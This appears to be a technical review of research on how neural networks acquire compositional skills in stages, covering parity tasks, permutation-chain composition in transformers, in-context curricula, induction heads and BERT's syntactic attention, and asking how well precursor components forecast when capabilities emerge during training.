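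Plain gradient descent can also produce a predictable order. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) used five independent three-bit parities, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power 1.6. In their model, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, so the second skill takes about 3 times as long as the first and the fifth about 13 times as long. After they fitted a single constant to a network with only one skill, the model predicted when a real network would learn each of the five.

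Someone monitoring this experiment would have repeatedly seen the first skill appear before the second, and could have used it to forecast the second accurately. The first skill is a precursor of the second but not a prerequisite. The forecasts would fail as soon as somebody changed the mixture of training data, and blocking the first skill would not prevent the second.

Liu and colleagues trained a network on x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and the product of all four bits, each equally often. It began to learn the four-bit parity just after it had finished learning the two pairs. This could have happened simply because longer parities have weaker gradients, so as a control they replaced the third task with x₅x₆x₇x₈, which is just as long and just as frequent but shares no bits with the pairs. The network learned this task much later, which shows that learning the pairs had helped it learn the original one.

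Even so, they were probably not indispensable. The networks of Barak and colleagues learned four-bit parities of 30 bits with no parts in the data at all, and Liu and colleagues used 32 bits. At four bits the parts save time, while at 16 bits they decide whether the network gets there within any realistic budget. A monitor that treated the absence of the pairs as proof of safety would have been wrong in the four-bit case. (Composing many permutations in a row is another task where the direct route quickly becomes too expensive.)

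Frequency can also reverse the learning order that dependency would suggest. Minniti and colleagues propose that a network next learns whichever available computation has the highest ratio of demand to difficulty. Demand is the share of examples that need the computation, and difficulty is measured given what the network can already do. They tested this on a two-level hierarchy in which each child task is the NAND of its parent's output and its own parity, keeping the functions fixed and changing only the mixture of questions. The networks learned the parents first when questions about children were 1.1 times as common as questions about parents, but learned most of the children first when questions about children were 5 times as common.

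At the higher ratio, a test of the parent tasks would have given no warning for most of the children. A network may still compute the parent's parity internally as part of answering the child's question, even if it can't answer questions about the parent. In that case, only a measurement inside the network could have detected the component.

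## Composing many permutations: a transformer that must learn short chains first

A shallow network can represent any parity, so parity is a poor test of skills that need many layers in sequence. Language models use such skills when they chain facts. Suppose a prompt states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a model has to combine both statements with a fact stored in its weights, that quarterbacks play football. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to motivate *k*-fold composition, a mathematical task in which steps given in the prompt alternate with steps stored in the weights.

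### A chain of two links

A permutation rearranges *N* elements. The task has *k* hidden permutations, π₁ to πₖ, which stay fixed throughout training, and *k* input permutations, σ₁ to σₖ, which change with every example. The model receives the input permutations and a starting element. It must apply π₁, then σ₁, then π₂, then σ₂ and so on to that element, and output the result. The hidden permutations never appear in the input, so the model must learn them from examples and store them in its weights. Each link in the chain is one hidden permutation followed by one input permutation, so the whole chain has *k* links.

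Here is a case with three elements and two links:

| Permutation | Sends 1 to | Sends 2 to | Sends 3 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ (hidden) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| σ₁ (in the input) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| π₂ (hidden) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| σ₂ (in the input) | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Starting from 1, π₁ leads to 2, σ₁ to 1, π₂ to 1 and σ₂ to 2, so the answer is 2.

A transformer can do this in two layers. It reads the input as six tokens, one for each entry of σ₁ and σ₂. In the first layer, π₁ sends 1 to 2, so the token for σ₁(1) attends to the token for σ₁(2) and copies its value, 1, which is the result of the first link. π₂ leaves 1 in place, so the token for σ₂(1) also attends to itself in this layer and stores its value, 2, which is the result of the second link when it starts from 1. In the second layer, the token for σ₁(1) holds a 1, so it attends to the token for σ₂(1) and copies the 2.

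Every token does this at the same time, for every starting point, so each further layer can join two finished chains of equal length into one twice as long. The first layer computes chains of one link, the second of two, the third of four, and so on. If *k* is a power of two, log₂(*k*) + 1 layers are enough for *k* links, so five layers are enough for 16. The decomposition is exact here because each longer chain consists of two half-length chains.

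### Training on full-length chains alone

A transformer can represent the solution, but training may not find it. Wang and colleagues prove a statistical-query lower bound like the one for parity. If a statistical-query learner sees only chains of *k* links, either the number of queries or their precision must grow exponentially with *k*. An average over *n* examples has an error of about 1/√*n*, so exponential precision requires exponentially many examples. Yet about *kN* log *N* examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations.

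The proof rests on a formula for how often a wrong guess gives the right answer. Suppose a learner guesses all the hidden permutations, and its guess for πᵢ sends *a*ᵢ elements to the right place. Averaged over inputs, its answers are correct with probability

1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × the product over all *i* of (*a*ᵢ − 1)/(*N* − 1).

A perfect guess for πᵢ contributes a factor of 1. A guess with exactly one element right, the average for random guessing, contributes a factor of 0. One such guess reduces the whole chain to chance, even if all the others are perfect.

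Better guesses earn some credit, but it disappears quickly. With five elements, swapping two destinations leaves three right, which gives a factor of one half. For a chain of 16 links, the formula gives these values:

| Hidden permutations with one such swap | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 8 | 20.3% |
| 16 | 20.001% |

Random guessing is right 20% of the time. A learner in the last row has most of every hidden permutation right, but it would need on the order of a billion examples to distinguish its guess from a random one. Unlike parity, this task gives some partial credit, but a learner that starts with no knowledge of the permutations still gets almost no indication of how to improve.

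### Adding the shorter chains

Wang and colleagues prove that including shorter chains in the training data removes the exponential difficulty. Their proof covers two kinds of curriculum and uses a version of the task in which a chain can start at any link and wrap around from the last to the first.

In the staged curriculum, the model trains on single links, then on chains of two, four, eight and so on. Each stage takes one gradient step on the attention weights, which determine where each token attends, and one on the readout weights, which turn a layer's result into an answer. The number of examples needed grows as *k*⁴*N*⁶, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the chain length *k* multiplies this number by 16, whereas it would square a number that grew as *N*ᵏ.

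In the mixed curriculum, the model sees all these lengths from the start. Training takes log₂(*k*) + 1 gradient steps on the attention weights and then one on the readout weights. A number of examples of the same order is enough, and the layers still learn from the bottom up.

A layer can't learn where to attend until the layer below it produces something useful. All attention weights start at zero, so every token attends equally to every other token and copies their average. A permutation contains each element exactly once, so this average is the same for every token and every input. In the next layer up, every token it could attend to therefore holds the same value. Changing where that layer attends doesn't change what it copies, so the gradient on its attention weights is zero.

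The first layer doesn't have this problem because it reads the input permutations directly. It learns the hidden permutations in the first step, after which its tokens hold different values. This gives the second layer a gradient, but the third still reads a uniform average, so its weights can't change yet. By then the first layer has almost stopped changing because each of its tokens puts nearly all its attention on one position. Each step therefore trains one new layer and doubles the length of chain the network can compute.

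Frequency determined the order in which the unrelated parities were learned, and it could reverse the order of learning in the NAND hierarchies of Minniti and colleagues. It couldn't make this transformer learn long chains before short ones, because the gradient from long chains would still be zero even if they were a hundred times as common.

This argument describes an idealised process with unlimited data and perfectly sharp attention. In actual training, attention is never perfectly sharp, and the later layers receive small unwanted gradients. The steps are very large, so these errors multiply from one step to the next. The proof can still control them because there are few steps and it makes the first layer's attention extremely sharp.

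Someone monitoring this process could rely on the order in which the model learns chain lengths, but would have very little time between them. The model learns each length one gradient step after the previous one, however long the chain. The mixed method also trains the readout weights last, so the model's answers become fully accurate only at the end. Attention patterns would show its progress more clearly.

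### What the experiments add

Wang and colleagues first reproduced the staged method with a five-layer transformer, five elements and 16 links. The loss on each chain length fell to zero after that length's stage, and the final model composed all 16 links correctly. With the mixed method, a four-layer transformer learned chains of eight links. The mixed run is the better test of the theory because the experimenters chose the order in the staged run.

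Both networks had the special design that the proofs assume. A third experiment used a standard transformer with learned embeddings and the Adam optimiser. The transformer learned four-link chains from 100,000 examples split evenly among chains of one, two and four links. The same kind of network failed when trained only on four-link chains.

This is good evidence that the shorter chains help an ordinary transformer, though, as with the 16-bit parity, a larger budget might have been enough without them. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions that chain two, three or four steps, without letting them write out the steps. The models learned, but the data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps. A curriculum reduced this requirement but did not remove it.

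### Assumptions behind the proofs

In their proofs, Wang and colleagues train the attention weights but fix the value matrices, which determine what a token copies from the place it attends to. They set these matrices so that each layer writes its result into a slot reserved for it. The fixed matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations, but they give the network its layout, with one layer for each length of chain. If the value matrices started at zero, their average gradient would also be zero and they would never begin to learn. Wang and colleagues suggest that a nonzero start or different data might solve this. The theorem explains the order of learning once the layout is in place, but not why an ordinary network would develop that layout.

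The lower bound has a different limitation, because it applies to the whole class of functions and not to any particular one. Take a learner whose first guess is that every hidden permutation leaves everything where it is. It fails on nearly every function in the class, but if the hidden permutations happen to do exactly that, it succeeds immediately. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that most hardness results for composition have this limitation. (Its main subject is geometric memory, a way of storing facts that can avoid step-by-step composition.)

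*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a common type of network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations, fails to learn any fixed parity above a minimum size. Wang and colleagues' theorem for permutations is weaker and doesn't rule out that a network could learn one particular long chain directly.

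### Who supplies the answers to shorter chains

The curricula also depend on correct answers for every shorter chain, which training data doesn't always include. Some tasks can be learned without them. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a grammar in which a label expands through several levels of symbols into a long sequence. It proves that a deep network, trained one layer at a time, can learn to recover the label from sequences and labels alone. The label is correlated with the low-level parts of the sequence, so the bottom layer can learn before the others do. In *k*-fold composition, the final answer is uncorrelated with the intermediate ones, so the training data has to include them.

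Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because the reward often depends only on the final answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model that already has every component skill and must learn which one to use at each step. If choosing the correct skill at every step gives the model a clearly higher chance of success than choosing another, training finds the correct sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. Otherwise, training can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong sequence. A model could therefore pass a test of every component and still not learn the composite, so a warning based on those tests would be a false alarm.

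A learner can also build its own curriculum. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies long computations that apply one unknown rule repeatedly, so any stretch of the computation is a smaller problem of the same kind. Its algorithm starts from a model that solves short blocks with reasonable probability, uses a checker for final answers, and composes the blocks into longer solutions. Without this decomposition, the starting model would need a reasonable chance of solving the full problem. If it solved each of 20 blocks half the time, independently, that chance would be about one in a million.

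This affects which test to use. A model that almost never solves the full problem may look harmless, but if it can solve the short blocks, further training of this kind could teach it to solve the full problem. The lead time would then depend mainly on when a developer started that training.

### Chains that arrive together

A model doesn't always learn short chains first, even when its training data includes all chain lengths. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on two tasks with the same structure, each requiring one to four hops backwards through a sequence. In the number task, each number is how many positions to jump back. In the letter task, the sequence is made of letter pairs, and the second letter of each pair is the first letter of the pair to visit next.

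The model learned the number task in order, from one hop to four, but learned all four lengths of the letter task almost simultaneously. Urrutia and colleagues explain the difference by the type of head each task needs. The number task uses heads that attend by position, and longer chains need more of them. These heads formed one after another, and accuracy on longer chains followed. The letter task uses heads that attend by symbol. Every chain length depended on one of these heads, in layer 11, and it was the last required head to form, so the model could solve all the lengths once it had formed.

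Testing one-hop questions would have given a warning in the first task but not in the second. Listing a task's steps is therefore not enough to predict the order in which they are learned, because they may all depend on the same component that forms late. Measuring the heads might have worked better in the letter task, since the other required heads formed before the last one.

### Curricula inside the prompt

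The curricula discussed so far change the training data as training proceeds. A prompt can also contain a curriculum, with examples of a task's parts followed by examples of the whole task. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on such prompts in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*.

Lee and colleagues' composite task is to compute *b* to the power *a*ˣ and take the remainder after division by 59. With *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *x* = 3, the inner power is 8, and 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4. The prompts don't state *a* or *b*, so the model must infer them from 24 examples, first of powers of *a*, then of powers of *b*, and finally of the composite. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained other models on the same kinds of examples but never put the parts and the composite in one prompt. They tested all the models on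 pairs of *a* and *b* that had not occurred together in training.

The models with a curriculum could answer the first composite question in a new prompt, before seeing any composite example. The others needed several examples and made more mistakes even then. But the order in which the models acquired these skills depended on how the 24 examples were divided:

| | Ten, ten and four examples | Four, four and 16 examples |
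|---|---|---|
| Composite, after several composite examples | Learned after the parts | Learned before the parts |
| Composite, with no composite example | Learned after the parts | Learned after the parts |
| Intermediate values readable inside the finished network | Throughout the composite examples | Mainly at the first composite question |

Every prompt contained 16 composite examples, so the model could infer the composite function directly from them and had less need for the parts. It needed the parts only for the first question, when it had no composite examples.

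Lee and colleagues looked for the intermediate values with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from a network's internal activity. In the ten-ten-four model, the values were clearest in the fifth and sixth layers, not the last, as one would expect if the network computed them before combining them. A probe can show that a value is present but not that the network uses it, and Lee and colleagues call their evidence correlational.

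They also ran a behavioural test that gets closer to the cause, giving each model examples of the parts for one pair of numbers, followed by composite examples for a different pair. The ten-ten-four model failed completely and didn't improve as it saw more composite examples, so it was evidently relying on the parts. The model with 16 composite examples improved slightly, which suggests it could partly do without the parts.

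The second model is the difficult one to monitor. Early in training, it could do the composite task when the prompt contained enough examples, even though it had learned neither part and probes found little trace of the intermediate values. Neither tests of the parts nor probes would have revealed this ability. If the monitor had defined the capability as doing the task without composite examples, the same tests would have given only a brief warning, because that ability appeared shortly after the model learned the parts.

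## Induction heads and syntactic attention: how circuits form in stages

In language models, unlike in parities and permutation chains, researchers have to find the components inside the network, and they have done so for only a few abilities. Two well-studied cases are the induction circuit, which continues patterns from earlier in the text, and a set of attention heads that link grammatically related words.

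Research on circuits can support three claims: that a component forms before an ability, that the model needs the component to learn the ability, and that the finished model still uses it. Early warning requires the first two to be true. The third matters for monitoring the same part of a network over time or inferring from a finished model how it learned. The evidence is fairly good that components form first but mixed on whether they are necessary for learning, and several finished models no longer rely on the heads that first produced the ability.

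### The induction circuit

Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again later. A good guess for the next word is "Lovelace". In general, after the sequence A B … A, the induction circuit predicts B. It uses two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Lovelace" then holds its own word and a mark meaning "preceded by Ada".
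2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current word, "Ada", with these marks. The mark at "Lovelace" matches, so the head attends to that position.
3. The induction head copies the word at that position, which makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word.

Without the marks, the second "Ada" could only match the first one, and that position holds no information about the word after it. Barez and colleagues explain that the two kinds of head together are enough to produce this behaviour in a small two-layer model. The circuit works for any A and B, so researchers can test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens.

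Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve predictions, by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved suddenly early in training, and induction heads formed at the same time. The change left a visible bump in the training loss. Kendiukhov (2025) reports in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that it came after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens and raised the measure from less than 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4.

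Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in ways that shifted when induction heads formed, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

If induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, detecting an induction head gives no advance warning of the improvement. Any warning would have to come from parts of the circuit that form earlier.

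### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) uses a method called clamping to investigate why the circuit forms so suddenly. Clamping holds some of the circuit's steps at their correct values from the start of training and lets the network learn the rest.

The network had two layers of attention. Each example contained pictures of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another picture of one of those characters. The network had to give that character's label. Labels were random in every example, so the network could not memorise which label went with which character. It first reached 50% accuracy by picking one of the two labels in the example, stayed there for a while, and then improved abruptly to 99.99%.

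Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into five steps. A first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies its content. A second-layer head then reads the relevant parts of its input, matches the final picture to the earlier one, and copies the label to the output. For the clamping runs, they left only one second-layer head active.

| Clamped from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
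| Nothing | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying the label | Nearly smooth decline |
| The first layer and matching | Smooth decline without a plateau |

The loss declined smoothly only when the network had one task left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: one in the first layer, one that does the matching, and one that copies the label. Earlier work had mostly focused on matching and treated copying as easy.

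They explain the sudden change with a toy model in which a network learns three vectors but the loss depends only on their product. The simplest version uses three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, whose product should be 1. The loss is ½(1 − *abc*)², so gradient descent changes *a* at the rate *bc*(1 − *abc*), and the other two follow the same pattern. If all three have the same small value *w*, each grows at a rate of about *w*². Barak and colleagues derived the same equation for a three-bit parity. In both cases, improving one part hardly reduces the loss while the others are still poor.

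If every number that still has to be learned starts at 0.01 and the clamped ones equal 1, the product rises as follows:

| Numbers still to be learned | Time until the product reaches 0.1 | Time until it reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Two | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| One | 0.1 | 2.3 |

With three numbers to learn, nearly all the visible progress happens in the last 2% of the time, but the numbers themselves start growing earlier. At time 90 each has reached 0.1, while their product is still 0.001. Someone who could measure each number would therefore get some warning, but the numbers grow together, so none is complete while another is still missing.

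The clamping runs show that supplying a finished component speeds up learning, but not that the network would fail without any particular head. Other experiments in the paper suggest that it wouldn't. With all eight second-layer heads active, several became induction heads. Removing the strongest from the finished network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and keeping it as the only second-layer head left accuracy at about 98%. Networks trained with any one of the eight second-layer heads also learned the task, but later. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads, and the induction heads used overlapping combinations of them. The task may well require marking each position with the token before it, but no particular head has to do the marking.

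Clamping also helps to explain why the jump comes later with some training data. A larger number of different characters slowed down the matching but not the copying, while a larger number of labels slowed down the copying but not the matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit. Each subcircuit also formed much faster when the others were clamped, so Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers could study the effect of a change in the data without waiting for the full jump. (Forecasts of when induction heads appear in ordinary training use properties of the data in a similar way.)

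### Syntactic attention and grammar

In "the bird builds ugly nests", "ugly" modifies "nests", and "nests" is the object of "builds". Linguists represent such links as a tree in which each word attaches to one other word. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied how these links appear in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words from the text on both sides.

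In BERT, some attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations. For example, one may link adjectives to their nouns, and another may link verbs to their objects. This pattern is called syntactic attention structure. Chen and colleagues measured it by choosing the best head for each relation and counting how often the word it attended to most was the correct one.

A separate test, BLiMP, measured the model's grammatical ability with 67,000 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other contains an error, such as "himself" where the subject requires "themselves". The model passes a pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

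In all three ordinary training runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention appeared suddenly at the start of this drop, and the grammar score began to rise suddenly later in the drop. The order was the same with continuous measures of both, so it doesn't come from the choice of metric.

This is good evidence that the component forms first, but the lead was at most about 10,000 steps in a run planned for a million. Chen and colleagues define the onset as the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply, found by comparing the slopes before and after. If that comparison requires data from 5,000 steps later, the interval they use as an example, much of the lead has passed before anyone can identify the onset.

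They then tested whether BERT needed syntactic attention by adding a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically linked words. In other runs they rewarded this attention, or penalised it only for the first 3,000 steps. After 300,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 1.76 | 62% |
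| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.55 | 76% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.17 | 77% |

With suppression throughout training, neither syntactic attention nor the grammar score showed a clear sudden rise. This is stronger evidence that the grammar gains require syntactic attention than removing heads from a finished model would provide, because a finished model may depend on a part that it could have learned to do without.

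Even so, "necessary" overstates the result. The suppressed models scored 62%, well above guessing, so they could still judge some grammar. The 13-point gap is also uncertain, because each of the two scores has a standard error of about five points. And the penalty discourages attention between related words for any purpose, so it may have damaged more than grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention.

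The suppressed models learned differently. Their loss began to fall at about 6,000 steps, much earlier than the usual drop, apparently because they relied more on distant words and less on nearby ones. Suppressing syntactic attention for just 3,000 steps lowered the loss slightly at 100,000 steps (1.75 instead of 1.77), but this advantage had disappeared by 300,000. After much longer suppression, syntactic attention no longer rose suddenly once the penalty was lifted. Results were worst when the penalty was lifted while the model was partway through learning the alternative. Someone monitoring training who saw no syntactic attention at the usual time could reasonably have predicted weaker grammar, but not an absence of grammar.

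Encouraging more syntactic attention left the grammar score about the same and made word prediction much worse. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between syntactic attention and grammar scores across 25 public BERT models that differ only in their seed. This is consistent with the suppression result if all 25 models had as much syntactic attention as grammar requires. However, someone who compared only finished models would have missed the connection between syntactic attention and grammar.

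### Training on the parts in order

If a circuit has prerequisites, training might go better when the data supplies them first. In September 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested this for the induction circuit in *What Should Data Teach?*. They divided the circuit into binding (attaching each token to the one before it), matching, and transport (copying the result to the output). In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, binding was usable while matching was still weak.

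This supports the expected order better than public checkpoints do. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined three models of about a billion parameters. In two of them, large numbers of previous-token heads and the first few induction heads appeared at the same checkpoint. But the checkpoints were too far apart to show which kind of head formed first. In Pythia, for example, one came at 1.1 billion tokens and the next at 6.3 billion.

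To test the effect of order, Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model three times on the same examples. One run began with examples that exercise binding and matching together, followed by examples chosen for matching. Another reversed that order, and the third mixed the two sets. The scores are perplexities, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, so lower is better.

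| Order of the examples | All text | Code | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding and matching, then matching | 7.669 | 4.043 | 41.42 |
| Interleaved | 7.687 | 4.056 | 41.37 |
| Matching, then binding and matching | 7.702 | 4.070 | 41.28 |

Putting the prerequisites first gave the best overall result, but by less than half a percent, and it gave the worst result on web text. Each order had only one run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

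They also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, with specially chosen examples moved to the first 1.2 billion. It reached the ordinary model's final perplexity at 82 billion tokens and finished with a slightly lower one, 12.50 against 12.56. This run changed both which examples came early and the order of the parts, so the advantage may not come from the order.

The training data in all of these runs included every example of the prerequisites, so the experiments test whether order helps, not whether the prerequisites are necessary. The 16-bit parity experiment did test necessity, because some networks saw no examples of its parts. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, so a language model probably gets enough practice at binding whatever order the text comes in.

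### Circuits that replace one another

Induction alone can't explain everything that models learn from a prompt. If a prompt lists some countries with their capitals and then gives "France", the answer "Paris" may not appear in the prompt. The model then can't copy it and has to infer the task from the examples.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, built a small version of this problem. They used three tasks, each of which assigned labels to the same 64 classes of item in a different way. A prompt contained four items with their labels, all from one task, and then an item without a label. A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned to supply the missing label in three stages:

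1. It ignored the examples and used only what it had memorised about the final item, which gave 30 to 40% accuracy.
2. It also used the labels in the prompt, but not which items they belonged to, and reached about 75%.
3. It joined each item to its label in the first layer, much as a previous-token head does, and used the pairs to reach 100%.

In the middle stage, the network works by elimination. Minegishi and colleagues analyse a simpler case with two tasks, in which each of *K* classes has its own label. The final item then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the prompt, it belongs to another item, so the other label must be correct. With four examples this happens with probability 4/(*K* − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess. The expected accuracy is 1/2 + 2/(*K* − 1), which is 79% for 8 classes, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. The accuracy of networks restricted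 to this circuit matched the formula almost exactly.

The formula also explains why the middle stage sometimes disappears. Looking at the labels alone hardly helps when there are many classes. In the experiments with three tasks, the network went straight from the first circuit to the last when there were 128 or 256 classes. It skipped both earlier circuits when items within a class varied widely, which makes memorising harder. The earlier circuits were therefore precursors of the final circuit and not prerequisites for it, although they always came first in the standard setting.

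With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. A smoothly rising score is therefore weak evidence that a model is developing gradually.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how real language models infer a task from examples. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that it no longer showed the task, then inserted a head's average output from intact prompts. If the correct answer became more probable, the head carried information about the task.

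In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, about 30 billion tokens later. Many of the strongest function-vector heads started as induction heads, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head. As the heads changed, their induction scores fell and their function-vector scores rose.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. But some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, which their hypothesis doesn't fully explain. They also consider that these heads may combine induction with other functions, so that their induction scores fall as their attention spreads. Researchers could settle the question by stopping induction heads from forming and checking whether function-vector heads still appear. Yin and Steinhardt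 leave this experiment to future work, so induction heads are a well-supported precursor to function-vector heads but not an established prerequisite.

The gap between the appearance of induction heads and function-vector heads is also less useful for early warning than its length suggests, because the models' accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to improve when the induction heads appeared. Detecting induction heads would have given plenty of warning of the function-vector heads, but no warning of the first gains in accuracy.

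Whether a finished model still uses its induction heads depends on the task. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also strong function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Someone who examined only finished models might conclude that induction has little to do with learning a task from examples, even if it was essential during training.

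### The same ability on different heads

Even when a model keeps using induction, it may come to rely on different heads. Xu compared the induction heads in three language models at the first checkpoint where any appeared with those at the end of training. The overlap (heads in both sets divided by heads in either) was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE 1B-7B. In OLMo 1B, the overlap was low only because more heads became induction heads later, but in the other two models some of the strongest early heads stopped showing the induction pattern. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found no overlap between the top-ranked heads early in training and those at the end in their 1.5-billion-parameter model.

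Xu then removed heads to see which still contributed. When the circuit first formed in Pythia, removing the heads that would later lose the pattern lowered accuracy on artificial induction prompts by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, removing them did not lower accuracy. By then these heads had become attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is.

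Earlier in training, one head in OLMoE attended to the correct induction target 156 times as strongly as to an average position, but by the end this ratio had fallen to 1. Removing the head still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points because it now attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which Xu considers another step of induction. The finished models answered only about 4 to 5% of the artificial prompts correctly, so chance could distort such figures, but removing random heads from the same layer had much less effect. Xu had only one training run per model, and the specific heads involved would probably differ in another run.

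A monitor should therefore scan all the heads at every checkpoint for each step of the circuit. Tracking only the original heads could make the ability appear to fade when it had only moved to other heads, and searching only for the standard induction pattern would have missed the OLMoE head.

Xu also reports that a head's outputs can become more varied across prompts before the induction pattern appears. In one Pythia head, Xu's measure of this variety rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the induction pattern first passed Xu's threshold at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint. The measure was high at or before that threshold in all ten of the final induction heads that Xu sampled. But it also rises in heads that become attention sinks or specialise in other ways, so using it to predict induction specifically would produce many false alarms.

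## Forecasting when induction heads appear

If a previous-token head forms well before the induction head, a developer could use the first to predict when the second will form. A useful prediction needs a date, a margin of error, and a known rate of false alarms. It also has to be more accurate than a guess based on the training settings alone.

### Predicting the date from the training settings

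That guess can be fairly good. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with different batch sizes (passages of text per update) and context sizes (tokens per passage). They dated the arrival of induction heads to the point where the best head's induction score starts to climb. With batch size *B* and context size *C*, the number of updates before that point is approximately

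574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62).

A run with 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update should therefore gain induction heads after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the updates needed by 23% but increases the tokens needed by 55%. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

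A high correlation over such a wide range can hide sizeable errors. Each Pythia training update uses 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that induction heads will appear after about 0.8 billion tokens. Yet Pythia models show almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens and strong induction at the next public checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. Part of the difference may arise because the formula predicts when induction starts to increase, not when it becomes strong.

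The formula also assumes that the heads will form, but they never did in contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. In other runs, Aoyama and colleagues controlled how often tokens repeated within a passage and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. They fitted a boundary for when the heads would form. At that boundary, the same token followed about 16% of the time if 90% of tokens were repeats, and about 37% of the time if only 10% were.

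This formula predicts that induction heads appear at the same point in training for every seed. In a check with three seeds at each of six settings, seeds at the same setting nearly matched. Baherwani and colleagues found more variation between Pythia seeds, probably because they timed single predictions rather than the heads themselves.

### A warning from inside each run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict the differences that remain between runs with identical settings. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their seed, on an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and stretches of text recurred at varying distances. If the distance had been fixed, a model could have copied from a set position without learning induction. Howe counted a run as having gained induction once its advantage on repeated random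 sequences reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests.

The warning came when the best previous-token score in the first layer passed 0.10. This score measures how much attention a head gives to the token just before the current one. The 30 runs passed 0.10 in almost the same order as they gained induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median time between the warning and induction was 975 steps, about 15% of training, with a range of 825 to 1,125 steps.

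A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, even though its median lead was only 50 steps. Howe chose its threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance, but it still fired 25 steps late in at least one run. A rule can rank runs almost perfectly by detecting the change as it happens, so a correlation is weak evidence of early warning unless the lead is reported with it.

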